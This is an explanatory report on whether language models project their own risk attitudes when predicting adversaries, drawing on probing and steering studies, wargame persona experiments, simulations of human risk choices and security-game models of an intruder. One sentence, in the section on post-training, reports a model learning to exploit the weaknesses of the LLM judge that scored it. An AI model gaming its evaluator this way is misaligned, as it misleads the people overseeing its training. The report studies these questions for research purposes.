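| Cautious (r = 0.5), expects a 50% chance of success | 95% | 49% |
| Indifferent to risk (r = 0), expects a 30% chance of success | 88% | 45% |

The update nearly rules out an intruder who is both indifferent to risk and fairly confident, but it barely distinguishes a cautious intruder from a pessimistic one. Seeing the same choice again would separate them only slowly, so a different kind of choice would be more informative. For example, a buyer might let the intruder choose between 40 for some stolen data and an even chance of 100 or nothing. The alarm wouldn't affect this choice, so the pessimistic intruder would probably gamble and the cautious one would probably take the 40.

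## Whether models represent themselves and others separately inside

A model that projects its own attitude to risk onto others and a model that treats everyone as a typical person can make identical forecasts, so behaviour alone may not show why a forecast is wrong. Researchers who have a model's weights can also examine its intermediate computations. If the model represents its own attitude to risk separately from an intruder's, they should be able to change one without changing the other.

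### What probes and steering can show

As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are its activations. A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read some fact from them. To find out whether a model registers that an intruder knows about the alarm, the researcher could write several hundred stories, half with an intruder who knows and half with one who doesn't. The researcher would then record the activations at the end of each story and fit

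P(knows) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

Here x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. If the probe also works on new stories, the activations contain the information or something correlated with it. The model may still not use it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tested this with a model moving around a grid. Editing internal states that were easy to decode had comparatively little effect on which moves the model preferred.

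Steering tests more directly whether a model uses a representation. The researcher picks a direction v, often the weights of a probe, and adds a multiple of it to the activations x while the model runs, giving x + αv. If the answers change more than they do for a random direction of the same size, the direction affects them. But steering doesn't show what the direction represents. A direction that makes a model choose gambles might represent a taste for risk, a belief that gambles pay off, or just a preference for larger numbers.

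### Tracking what different characters believe

The best-known early result comes from *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024). In one of the paper's stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The researchers added a statement about what the pitcher contained. They then trained probes on the attention heads of Mistral-7B-Instruct, which carry information between tokens, to predict whether the statement was true and whether Noor would think so. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at predicting what Noor would think, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate.

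The researchers then steered Mistral and a second model, DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, along a direction that marks false statements the character believes. The table shows how often each model chose the correct answer from two options about the character's belief.

| Model | Character saw the change | Character did not see it | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral, steered | 85% | 66% | 58% |
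| DeepSeek | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek, steered | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Mistral got much better at telling apart the version of a story in which the character saw the change and the version in which the character missed it. DeepSeek's accuracy rose by 27 points when the character missed the change and fell by only 10 when the character saw it, but it got both versions of a story right barely more often than before. A random direction made almost no difference to either model. The direction that helped Mistral tell the versions apart also raised its accuracy at predicting what a character with a false belief would do, from 30% to 40%.

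The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes this result as a distinction between self and other. However, the "self" in the experiment is an all-knowing observer of the story. The probes separated what Noor believes from what is true, and a model could make that distinction well while still attributing its own tastes to Noor.

Later work has examined how models keep such beliefs apart. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found that when a question asks about a character's belief, the model looks back to the action the character saw. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models from three families sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found one component of the activations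 that holds a colour and another that selects whether the answer comes from Anna's belief or reality.

To test this, the researchers copied each component from one prompt into another. Copying the colour component changed the answer to the colour in the source prompt. A component trained to control answers about Anna's belief kept 87% to 95% of its effect on answers about the real cup, so the model represents both colours in the same format. Copying the component that selects between belief and reality always switched which one the model reported, without carrying over the source prompt's colour. When the researchers removed this component from OLMo-2-7B, the model's accuracy on questions about beliefs fell from 96% to zero, which is good evidence that the model normally uses it.

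Models may track other agents' beliefs using mechanisms that have little to do with minds. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) found attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. The same pattern appeared when the representation was a photograph rather than a belief. Detecting outdated representations would help a model reason about an intruder who doesn't know about an alarm, but not about how much risk the intruder accepts.

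Models sometimes fail to separate what they know from what someone else believes, even for simple facts. *Mechanist* (2026) gives the example of a model that knows the 2026 World Cup final is in New Jersey and reads that James thinks it is in Los Angeles. Asked what James believes, the model may answer New Jersey. It may also make the opposite mistake and say that the final really is in Los Angeles. The paper reports such failures in GPT, Gemini, Claude and several open model families. The first mistake resembles projection, except that the model attributes its own knowledge to James rather than its own attitudes.

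### Goals and attitudes to risk

No published study appears to have decoded another agent's risk tolerance from a language model's activations. The closest work on goals is *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026), which trained probes on Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B as they played repeated games. One test used the probes to identify which of two types the opponent was. When the types differed in how often they chose each action, probes on the larger models were right more than 75% of the time. When the types differed in their payoffs, the closest equivalent to a difference in goals, accuracy was much lower and sometimes close to chance.

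The payoff test also assumed a rational opponent. To identify the opponent's type, a model had to work out how each type would play in equilibrium, so the test couldn't show whether the model had noticed an unusual attitude to risk.

The models did not fully use the information the probes could decode. Sobotka and colleagues calculated that a model would have raised its expected payoff in about 95% of games by acting on the decoded estimate of its opponent's strategy. Steering that estimate moved the model's play in the expected direction in only about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance.

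Researchers have had more success decoding what a model itself is about to do. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) predicted GPT-OSS-20B's next move on a grid with 66% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) predicted the risks that a Gemma model took on a slot machine. The record of the game explained 14% of the variation, and adding features of the model's activations raised that to about 20%.

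*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing a model's own preferences with someone else's. The researchers had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks, scored each task from those choices, and trained a probe to predict the scores. They then applied the probe while the model played other characters. An "evil" character's preferences correlated slightly negatively with the model's usual ones (−0.15). If the probe had tracked only the model's usual preferences, its predictions should also have correlated negatively with the character's. Instead, they correlated at +0.24, which is weak but in the right direction.

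The probe's direction also controlled the characters' choices. When the researchers added it to the tokens describing one task and subtracted it from those describing the other, the chance that the model chose the first task rose from about 5% to 95%, averaged over six characters. The characters seem to share a direction that represents how much the current speaker likes something, though they like different things.

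It's unclear how general this is. In the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, steering had no comparable effect, and a probe trained on the default assistant was almost uninformative about a version fine-tuned to be a sadist. Also, the model was playing these characters, which might work differently from predicting what a character will do.

### Changing a model's own attitude to risk

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, began by measuring which gambles Gemma-2-9B-Instruct preferred. Each gamble could pay $0, $50 or $100, and the probabilities of these payouts varied between gambles. The model chose between two gambles, and the researchers replaced the one it rejected with a new random gamble. They repeated this for 3,000 choices and took the gambles that won most often as the ones the model preferred. The procedure is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo,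 which estimates a distribution by repeatedly sampling from it.

The researchers then asked the model how much each gamble appealed to it and recorded its activations. They fit a regression to predict these preferences from the activations and used its coefficients as the steering direction. They tested the direction on four choices, such as an 80% chance of $4,000 against a certain $3,000. Adding it made the model choose the risky option more often, and subtracting it made the model more cautious. A direction built from lists of words such as "danger" and "safety" had little effect. The paper charts the size of these shifts but doesn't give percentages. Steering had a negligible effect on the smaller Gemma-2-2B-Instruct because that model already chose the risky option every time.

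The direction may partly represent how attractive a gamble is instead of a taste for risk, because the first step measures in large part how good the gamble is. For example, anyone would prefer a 90% chance of $100 to a 10% chance, regardless of their taste for risk.

In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) found that a single direction may not capture a general attitude to risk. They compared nine ways of finding a direction in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models decided how many cards to turn over, or how far to pump up a balloon, before stopping with their winnings. They also answered personality and risk questionnaires.

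| Source of the direction | Changed behaviour | Changed questionnaire answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own choices in the task | 16 of 16 tests | Weakly and inconsistently |
| Descriptions of personality or of risk-taking people | 0 of 40 tests | 31 of 40 tests |

A direction based on a model's choices in one task kept only 7% of its effect in the other, so steering a model to turn over more cards would barely increase how much it pumps the balloon.

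Training can produce a broader change. Wang and colleagues trained models to choose according to a specified utility function, as Buchanan and Foster did with Llama. They compared this training with two simpler methods. Telling Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to be aggressive raised its score on a 13-question risk questionnaire from 22.7 to 44.6, and telling it to be cautious lowered the score to 15.9. Prompts like these changed the models' general attitude to risk but could not set a particular value of r.

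In the second method, the models were shown up to 40 choices based on the target utility function and had to follow the same pattern. Adding examples did not bring their choices closer to the target. This comes close to testing whether a model can infer risk tolerance from past choices, but the models were imitating the examples rather than predicting what another agent would do.

Training worked much better, and the most effective method rewarded the model for preferring the target's choice to the alternative. With a target r of 0.71, the trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct matched 92.8% of new choices, while the target function itself would have predicted 96.8%. The models trained to seek risk most strongly also rated everyday risks as less serious. The changes were largest for financial risks, probably because the models were trained on lotteries.

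### Shifting the attitude and checking the predictions

Researchers can use these tools to check whether changing a model's own attitude to risk also changes its predictions about a fixed target agent.

The invented Model A, whose own r is 0.6, forecasts the choices of a target with a true r of 0.2 as if that r were 0.4. It therefore predicts that the target will value a 50% chance of 100 at 31.5. If the target is an intruder choosing between a file server worth 40 and a database that offers this gamble, Model A predicts that the intruder will take the file server. An experimenter could then steer Model A's own r to zero. If the model gives its own attitude half the weight in its forecast, the r it attributes to the intruder falls to 0.1 and the predicted value of the gamble rises to 46.3, so it now predicts that the intruder will try for the database. If the model represents the intruder's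 attitude separately, the prediction doesn't change.

A model that wrongly treats the target as a rational agent would also predict no change. The experimenter would have to score the forecasts against the target's real choices to distinguish this error from an accurate representation of the target.

The main complication is that steering may change how the model treats any mention of risk. When Zhu, Yan and Griffiths had Gemma rate 150 everyday risks, such as bungee jumping and cheating in an exam, steering along directions found in the same way also changed the ratings. If steering makes the alarm seem less dangerous, the model will predict a bolder intruder even if that prediction doesn't depend on its own attitude to risk. Stating the odds in the prompt and asking the steered model to rate the danger would both help separate these effects.

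The experimenter could also have the model predict the choices of a program that follows a stated rule, such as taking any sure amount of 40 or more. The right answer doesn't depend on anyone's attitude to risk, so a change in these predictions would mean that steering had altered how the model handles gambles in general.

| Model's own choices | Forecast for the intruder | Danger ratings and forecast for the program | Likely explanation |
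|---|---|---|---|
| Change | Changes | No change | Projection, or a shared direction |
| Change | Changes | Change | Steering affected every mention of risk |
| Change | No change | No change | Separate attitudes, or a direction too narrow to affect forecasts |

If a model represents its own attitude and the intruder's along the same direction, steering along that direction will move both, which can look like projection even if the model doesn't attribute its own attitude to the intruder. The characters that Gilg and colleagues studied had different preferences, yet steering along one direction moved them all. Training partly avoids this problem, because the experimenter can train the model only on its own choices and add nothing to its activations while it makes the forecast. But training also changed how Wang and colleagues' models rated danger, so the same checks would still be necessary.

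A forecast that doesn't change is hard to interpret too. The direction might work only in the task that produced it, so the experimenter should also measure the model's own choices in the intruder scenario. Steering can also change what a model does without changing how it describes itself. A forecast about an intruder might stay the same for that reason, rather than because the model represents itself and others separately. Asking the steered model to forecast its own choices, in the same wording, would help distinguish these explanations.

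Nobody appears to have published this experiment. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths measured the steered model's choices, ratings and comments, but not its predictions about anyone else. Anyone could now run the test on a small open model, but only the developers of closed models such as Claude and GPT have access to their activations. The failure to steer Qwen-3.5-122B also suggests that results from small models may not carry over.

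## Whether describing an adversary changes how the model plays it

If a model plays the intruder too cautiously, an analyst can add a line to the prompt saying that the intruder is reckless. Anyone can do this, whereas few analysts can retrain a model or edit its activations. Researchers disagree about how well such descriptions work, partly because they have tested very different kinds. Telling a model what a character is trying to do often changes its behavior more than telling it who the character is.

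### Pacifists, sociopaths, hawks and doves

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared 214 national security experts with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o in a war game set near the Taiwan Strait. The experts, in 48 teams, advised the American president on a stand-off between a US carrier group and many small Chinese militia vessels. In the second of two moves, the teams had to plan a response to China's reaction after a new AI-enabled weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The models played the same game by writing a six-person team's discussion and then giving the team's decisions. The researchers ran 80 games with each version of the prompt.

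The prompts described each player's professional background, age and gender, among other things. Changing the mix of backgrounds made no statistically significant difference to how often teams chose any of the 21 possible actions, for any of the models. Making teams entirely of "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference either. With 80 games per version, the experiment could have missed a change of up to about 15 percentage points in how often teams chose an action, but one would expect pacifists and sociopaths to differ by more than that.

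The same models did respond to orders. The president had given every team three priorities: protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalating the crisis. Including these priorities in the prompt changed all three models' first moves, but GPT-3.5 fired at the Chinese vessels more often, despite the instruction to avoid escalation. The orders may have hidden some of the effect of personality, because pacifists and sociopaths received the same ones.

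Another possible reason for the result is that a single model wrote every character's lines. Its characters made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the prompt stressed that they had to reach agreement through discussion. The characters were also American advisers, so the experiment tested whether a model could portray people described to it, but not an adversary.

Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, found a large effect, whereas Lamparth and colleagues had found none. Their system, Snow Globe, runs war games in which players describe their moves in their own words. In one game, language models led two fictional countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, that wanted the same province. Each leader had either a "dove" persona, which aimed to avoid war at all costs, or a "hawk" persona, which pursued a national goal "even if it requires starting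 a war". After both leaders stated their plans, a model acting as moderator wrote an account of the following year.

| Leaders | Runs with armed conflict |
|---|---|
| Two doves | 1 of 20 |
| A dove and a hawk | 4 of 20 |
| Two hawks | 14 of 20 |

The difference between the first two rows could easily be chance, but the rise to 14 could not. The moderator may have introduced some of the wars, since it was told to combine the plans into a story and include unexpected consequences. But it had the same instructions in every run, so the personas must account for most of the difference.

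The personas were close to orders, so a model could produce this pattern by following the stated goal, without any idea of how a hawkish leader thinks. Similarly, if an analyst tells a model that the intruder wants the database even at the risk of arrest, the model will probably predict an attempt on the database, but the analyst has supplied that prediction. Describing the intruder's background and past crimes would be a more informative test, because the model would have to infer the goal and the tolerance for risk. Snow Globe also used a separate call to the model for each leader and let the leaders do anything they could describe, so the wording of the personas may not fully explain why its results differed from those of the Taiwan game.

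The CIA later used Snow Globe in its own research. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025), published in the CIA journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes an April 2025 game in which six people worked with assistants based on GPT-4o. The players chose from six personas, including a Pacifist, an Aggressor and a Tactician. The personas responded in distinctive ways, sometimes without prompting from the player. When a player asked about Ukraine, for example, the Tactician covered both the short and the long term but steered the player towards the country's immediate role.

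An earlier trial, which used the much smaller Mistral 7B with personas based on what each participant had said they wanted in an assistant, had gone less well. Brennan and colleagues were surprised by how alike these assistants were, though they attributed some of this to their survey and how they had built the personas. In testing, Mistral 7B also often leaned towards diplomatic negotiation when that did not fit the assigned role, as did GPT-3.5 to a lesser degree. The article gives no counts, and the personas in the April game were advisers to the players, not opponents, but a drift towards diplomacy would be a serious fault in a model meant to play an aggressor.

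### A Russia that was too measured

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a wargame that the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran in November 2025. Fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from twelve NATO countries played against Russia, which was run by a model Wolfe calls "ChatGPT 4.0". The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform, escorted by warships, anchored in Norway's exclusive economic zone near Svalbard. Over five turns, the participants tried to agree on a response by majority, and the model produced a single Russian decision that could combine several actions. A gamemaster checked its output for obvious errors but did not rewrite it.

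The attachés and four outside experts on Russia found the model's play coherent. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels to block the way, protested to the UN Security Council and banned exports of Arctic crude oil. It also staged media footage that made the boarding look like aggression, and used deniable underwater operations to discourage another attempt. In response, some attachés wanted to keep up the pressure, while others feared losing the public argument. The reviewers recognised the mix of legal claims, deniable action and limited military pressure from Russia's real behaviour.

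They also found the model too measured. It never made a direct nuclear threat, never took an action that seemed disproportionate or emotional, and never used the personal, coercive contacts between heads of state that Russia has used in past crises. One expert said that Russia often treats escalation as a repeated game of chicken, which the model hardly ever did. It once proposed a UN-hosted conference on the Arctic environment, which did not seem to serve any Russian aim.

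The prompt also encouraged this restraint. It scored possible actions and included a penalty for escalation, based on the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. Such a penalty can produce the same choices as a dislike of risk. For example, the intruder who is indifferent to risk values the gamble on the database at 50 and the file server at 40. If the prompt included a penalty of 15 for any option that might set off an alarm, the database would fall to 35 and the model would choose the file server. An observer who did not know about the penalty would conclude that the model had played the intruder as cautious.

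The prompt also included very little about Putin himself. It gave his government more weight than any other institution, but left out his tolerance for risk, personal style and likely reaction to humiliation. It also omitted the GRU, the Russian military intelligence agency behind many aggressive covert operations. Wolfe concludes that the prompt described an institution instead of a regime, and recommends adding a profile of the leader that can override the model's usual calculations.

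Wolfe also suspects that models trained on a broad range of text default to reasonable, consensus-style answers. That may be true, but one game with one prompt cannot show how much of the restraint came from the model rather than from the penalty and the missing profile. The institute could test this by replaying the same turns with the penalty removed, with a leader profile added, and with both changes. Payne's prompts included leader profiles, and the models in those games made nuclear threats, but the scenarios and available actions were also very different.

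The reviewers' verdict is also limited because they could compare the model's Russia only with their own understanding of the country. Nobody knows what the real Russia would have done, and no human team played Russia for comparison. Some of their complaints were not about restraint. Participants felt that the model kept up the pressure whatever NATO did, as if it had decided in advance. It also offered Poland better terms for liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland.

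Models are not always this restrained. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which five models played eight countries in a simulated two-week crisis. All five were prone to sudden escalation, including nuclear escalation, and their decisions followed no predictable pattern. An analyst therefore cannot correct for a model's restraint by assuming that the real adversary will always be somewhat bolder.

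### Matching the choices of human players

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, March 2026) tested six models on four simulations that American universities had already run with students. Three covered international tensions in the Middle East, in the Arctic, and between the United States, China and Taiwan, and the fourth covered a wildfire in the United States. In each round, the students representing a country or organisation chose one economic, one security and one political action from short menus. The models received the same briefings and menus, and the researchers counted how often the models' choices matched the students'.

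| Model | Agreement in round 1 | Agreement in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

Each menu had three to six options, so random guessing would agree with the students 17% to 33% of the time. In the second round, even the best models may have done little better.

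Solopova and colleagues suggest that models and people update their strategies differently as a crisis develops. Two features of the study's design may explain the difference more simply. First, the students discussed the results of the first round before making their next choices, while the models' prompt asked for every country's decisions in both rounds at once, so the models chose their second moves without seeing how the students' first round had turned out. Second, the wildfire simulation, where agreement was highest, had only one round. Leaving it out of the second-round figures would have lowered them even if the models had done equally well in both rounds of the other three simulations.

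The models most often justified their choices by appealing to strategic stability and de-escalation, which GPT-4o classified as the main argument in 34% to 38% of each model's explanations. Solopova and colleagues conclude that the models share a preference for stability that may limit how well they can represent adversaries who think in terms of power. However, this category also covered deterrence, the balance of power and signals to adversaries, so some of these explanations may have been quite hostile. The paper gives no similar breakdown for the students, who may have used the same diplomatic language.

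The models escalated despite their cooperative language. Every model chose significantly more severe actions in the second round than in the first, and the students also escalated. Claude, Mistral and Qwen emphasised sanctions and supply-chain measures more than the students did. An analyst should judge a model playing an adversary by its moves, even if it explains them in terms of stability.

### Checking simulated people against real ones

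Researchers can compare simulated members of the public with real people, but they cannot check a simulated Russia against the real Russia's choices. When simulating the public, a model might get the average right but make people too similar, or reproduce a group's variety without being able to predict individual members.

In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, GPT-4o and o1-mini predicted people's lottery choices from their age, gender, education, income and city. The table shows the average best-fit r for the real choices and for the simulated ones.

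| City | Real participants | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.42 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| Hong Kong | 0.77 | 1.62 | 0.51 |
| Dhaka | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Nanjing | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

GPT-4o portrayed people as more cautious than they were in every location, and o1-mini did the same except in Hong Kong, where it portrayed them as bolder than they were. These errors are large enough to change a prediction. The Nanjing participants' average risk attitude was 0.13, below the 0.24 at which the two options are equally attractive, so an intruder with that attitude would try for the database. With GPT-4o's figure of 0.36, the intruder would take the files.

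GPT-4o ranked the four cities correctly, from Hong Kong as the most cautious to Nanjing as the least. But participants in different cities chose between different lotteries, and the lotteries alone may have produced this ranking. The simulated risk attitudes also had a similar, roughly bell-shaped distribution in every city, while the real distributions varied more and sometimes had almost two peaks. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* concludes that the models applied a fairly generic attitude to everyone. The study estimated each person's attitude from the same few demographic facts, so it could not show whether the models captured differences between people of the same age, gender, education and income.

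The prompt told the models to pay particular attention to expected values, which should have made the simulated people less cautious. GPT-4o's errors therefore don't look like the assumption of rationality that Liu and colleagues found in models that reasoned first. They could come from projection or from a mistaken belief about people. Measuring the models' own choices might have helped to distinguish these explanations, but the study did not do this. Translating the prompt into Chinese, the language of most of the original data from Nanjing and Hong Kong, made the predictions worse, and GPT-4o's r for Nanjing rose from 0.36 to 0.95.

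Stating a person's attitude to risk affects how a model plays that person much more than listing demographic facts does. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, 764 people and many copies of Llama-3.3-70B each searched for food at one of nine locations. The higher-numbered locations had more food but a greater risk of attack by a predator. Some copies had personas that stated their attitude to risk and whether they intended to seek or avoid it. The table shows how people and models behaved when they played alone.

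| Player | Average location | Turns that ended in an attack |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.9 | 33% |
| Llama without a persona | 4.3 | 24% |
| Llama, averse persona | 3.1 | 15% |
| Llama, neutral persona | 4.5 | 27% |
| Llama, risky persona | 7.2 | 58% |

Without personas, the model was somewhat more cautious than people, and its copies differed less from one another than people did. Adding personas made the copies differ more than people. The standard deviation of the average locations was 0.70 without personas and 1.89 with them, compared with 1.36 for people. But the researchers chose the personas and how many copies received each one, so this variety does not show that the model represents how much real people differ.

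The model remained risk-averse under the "neutral" persona. In this report's terms, the study's estimates correspond to an r of about 0.30 with that persona, 0.35 with no persona, 0.67 with the averse persona and −0.40 with the risky one. If the same attitudes carried over to the burglary, the "neutral" intruder would still be cautious enough to leave the database alone. An analyst who uses a persona prompt should therefore measure the attitude it produces.

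The personas were also less successful when players worked in pairs, with each pair going to the midpoint of its members' choices and sharing the result. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* reports that people and models both moved towards their partners on average, but the bolder partner compromised more among people and the more cautious one among models. On the next turn, people moved about 0.37 of a step closer for each step between them and their partner, compared with only 0.08 for the models. People also adjusted to their partner's latest move, while the models did not detectably do so. A persona can thus give a model roughly the right willingness to take risks without making it respond to others as a person would. Such a model might miss how an intruder who is watching the defenders changes plans.

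The closest of these comparisons to security work is about users instead of attackers. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) built 30 tests from 15 published studies of people and ran them on twelve models. The tests covered attitudes, behaviour and how the two fit together. The models' average scores ranged from 50 to 64 out of 100. Bigger models were not reliably better, and GPT-4.1 scored about ten points lower than GPT-4.1 Mini. The scores are for whole populations, so they don't show whether a model could predict a particular user.

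Most of the behaviour tests compare how often people do something in two situations, such as giving personal details on a casual website and on a formal one. A simulation scores 50 if the two situations make no difference, and more as the ratio between them grows. If simulated people disclose details 1.4 times as often on the casual site, the simulation scores only 54, even if real people showed the same ratio. A score above 95 requires a ratio of more than about 60. A very high score may therefore mean that the simulation exaggerated the effect, and the average behaviour score of 56 does not necessarily mean that the simulation missed it.

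Li and colleagues compared four kinds of persona, from a list of demographic facts to a description written for the particular test. One question was about whether people shred or burn personal documents before throwing them away. When the descriptions covered people's general approach to security and privacy, 461 of the 759 simulated people gave the most careful of five answers, and 125 mentioned practical obstacles such as not owning a shredder. When the descriptions covered the specific topic of the questionnaire, 754 of the 759 gave the most careful answer, so the extra detail removed almost all the variation in answers to this question.

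In another test, the detailed portraits worked better. Simulated people with a general security profile nearly always gave a website false information, whether or not it displayed a link to a privacy policy. With portraits written for the situation, all 100 gave false information when there was no link, but only 21 did when there was one. The people with detailed portraits treated the link as a reason to trust the site, while those with general profiles distrusted every site. By analogy, telling a model that an intruder is "paranoid" might make it predict that the intruder will be cautious in every situation. Describing how the intruder reacts to particular signs of detection might make the model's predictions more specific but also more exaggerated.

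### Whether training softens hostile characters

Developers train models to be honest and helpful, so a model might struggle to play someone who is neither. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had models play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. They told each model that it was an expert actor and gave it the character's profile and a scene. Another language model then deducted points for words, thoughts or actions that did not fit the character.

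| Type of character | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

The scores are averages over the models tested, which included Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. Most of the decline came between flawed but good characters and egoists, so the models had trouble playing selfish characters even when those characters meant no harm. Letting the models reason before answering did not help.

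Besides making villains nicer, the models sometimes made them openly aggressive instead of manipulative. In a scene where two schemers try to manipulate each other, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with insults, shoving and threats of violence. One of the schemers also gave away valuable information for almost nothing. GLM-4.6, which scored highest on villains, wrote a tense exchange in which each character probed the other for weaknesses. Yi and colleagues suggest that safety training discourages deception more strongly than open aggression.

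If that pattern carries over to security work, a model might make an intruder too reckless rather than too timid. A patient intruder would create a hidden administrator account and wait for months, but a model that portrays deceit poorly might have that intruder steal the database and set off the alarm. The company would then prepare for a noisy attack and could miss the quiet one. Asking the model to make its intruder more aggressive would worsen this error.

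The evidence that safety training causes the problem is weaker. Yi and colleagues point out that the Claude models ranked much lower for playing villains than for general conversation. But Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3 scored lower still on villains, and nothing in the study shows that these two had stronger safety training. There is also no obvious reason for safety training to discourage loyalty, yet villains described as loyal lost more points on average (3.74) than those described as manipulative (3.39) or cruel (3.33). There were only 23 loyal villains, but loyal paragons also lost more points than kind ones. Villains may be more complicated to write, and the judge was a language model whose own training could have affected how it judged their behavior.

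A better test of the cause compares a model before and after post-training, as several recent papers have done for ordinary human behaviour. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that post-training made models' behaviour less like people's across model families, sizes and training objectives. Each new generation of models was more human-like before post-training, but post-training also reduced that likeness by more. *SimBench* (2025) found that models without post-training were more accurate on questions where people's answers varied widely, while post-trained models were more accurate where most people agreed. An unusual intruder's choices may therefore be among those that post-training makes a model less likely to produce.

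Other work suggests that post-training also makes simulated people nicer. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) argues that post-training fixes the model's identity as a "helpful agent", so that everyone it simulates turns out better than the average human. It also shows that post-trained models are worse at predicting the text of real Reddit discussions than the same models before post-training. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *OdysSim*, describe post-trained models as too agreeable and too alike. They trained a Qwen3 base model further to imitate people, and the resulting 8-billion-parameter model came first or joint first on 8 of 23 tasks. When another language model served as the judge during this training, the model learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses, and Zhou and colleagues had to detect and correct this exploitation.

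These comparisons make it plausible that post-training distorts hostile characters, but they are about people in general. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) compares matched models with and without post-training on how well they simulate people's opinions. Researchers could apply the same design to attackers by giving both versions of a model the same description of a burglar or hacker whose later choices are on record, then comparing their predictions with what the person did. Post-training would be the likely cause if only the post-trained version made the attacker too timid or too noisy. If both versions made the same mistake, the description or the text they had both learned from would be a more likely cause.

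## What a wrong model of the attacker costs in security analysis

A wrong prediction about an intruder does harm only when someone acts on it. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), covers the use of language models in intelligence analysis, operational planning, decision support and cyber operations. Organisations generally limit which data these systems can see, and planning systems have no authority to carry out decisions. But CNAS reports growing pressure to relax such limits as models improve, and quotes the Defense Department's view, in a January 2026 strategy, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

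The paper is mainly about models that pursue the wrong objectives, not models that misjudge an opponent. But analysts and planners have to estimate what an adversary will do. If they use a model for that estimate, its mistakes about the adversary can affect a decision even when a person makes it.

### How much protection is enough

Researchers study this kind of decision with Stackelberg security games, in which the defender moves first. The defender has too few guards to cover every target, so it commits to a probability of protecting each one. The attacker then picks a target, knowing these probabilities from observation but not where the guards will be on a particular day. *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) lists several systems based on such games. Los Angeles airport has used one since 2007 to randomise vehicle checkpoints, and the US air marshals have used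 another since 2009.

The company with the intruder on its file server faces a small version of this problem. The intruder can take files worth 40 for certain or try for a database worth 100. If the company stops attempts on the database with probability c, the intruder succeeds with probability 1 − c, and it makes the attempt when

(1 − c) × 100^(1−r) > 40^(1−r)

The company therefore deters the attempt if c is above 1 − 0.4^(1−r). This threshold is about 0.37 for a risk-averse intruder with r = 0.5, 0.60 for a risk-neutral one, and 0.67 for a risk-seeking one with r = −0.2.

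Suppose losing the files costs the company 40 and losing the database costs it 200, because of fines and lawsuits. A failed attempt costs nothing, and each percentage point of protection costs 0.5. The table gives the company's average total cost. At exactly 0.60 the risk-neutral intruder has no preference, and we assume it takes the files.

| Protection | Intruder has r = 0.5 | Intruder has r = 0 | Intruder has r = −0.2 |
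|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 58.5 | 144.5 | 144.5 |
| 0.60 | 70 | 70 | 110 |
| 0.67 | 73.5 | 73.5 | 73.5 |

A company that assumes r = 0.5 sets protection at 0.37 and expects to lose only the files. If the intruder is indifferent to risk, it tries for the database and succeeds 63% of the time, so the average loss from theft is 126 instead of 40. The opposite mistake costs much less, since a company that prepares for the risk-seeker but faces a cautious intruder wastes 15 on unneeded protection.

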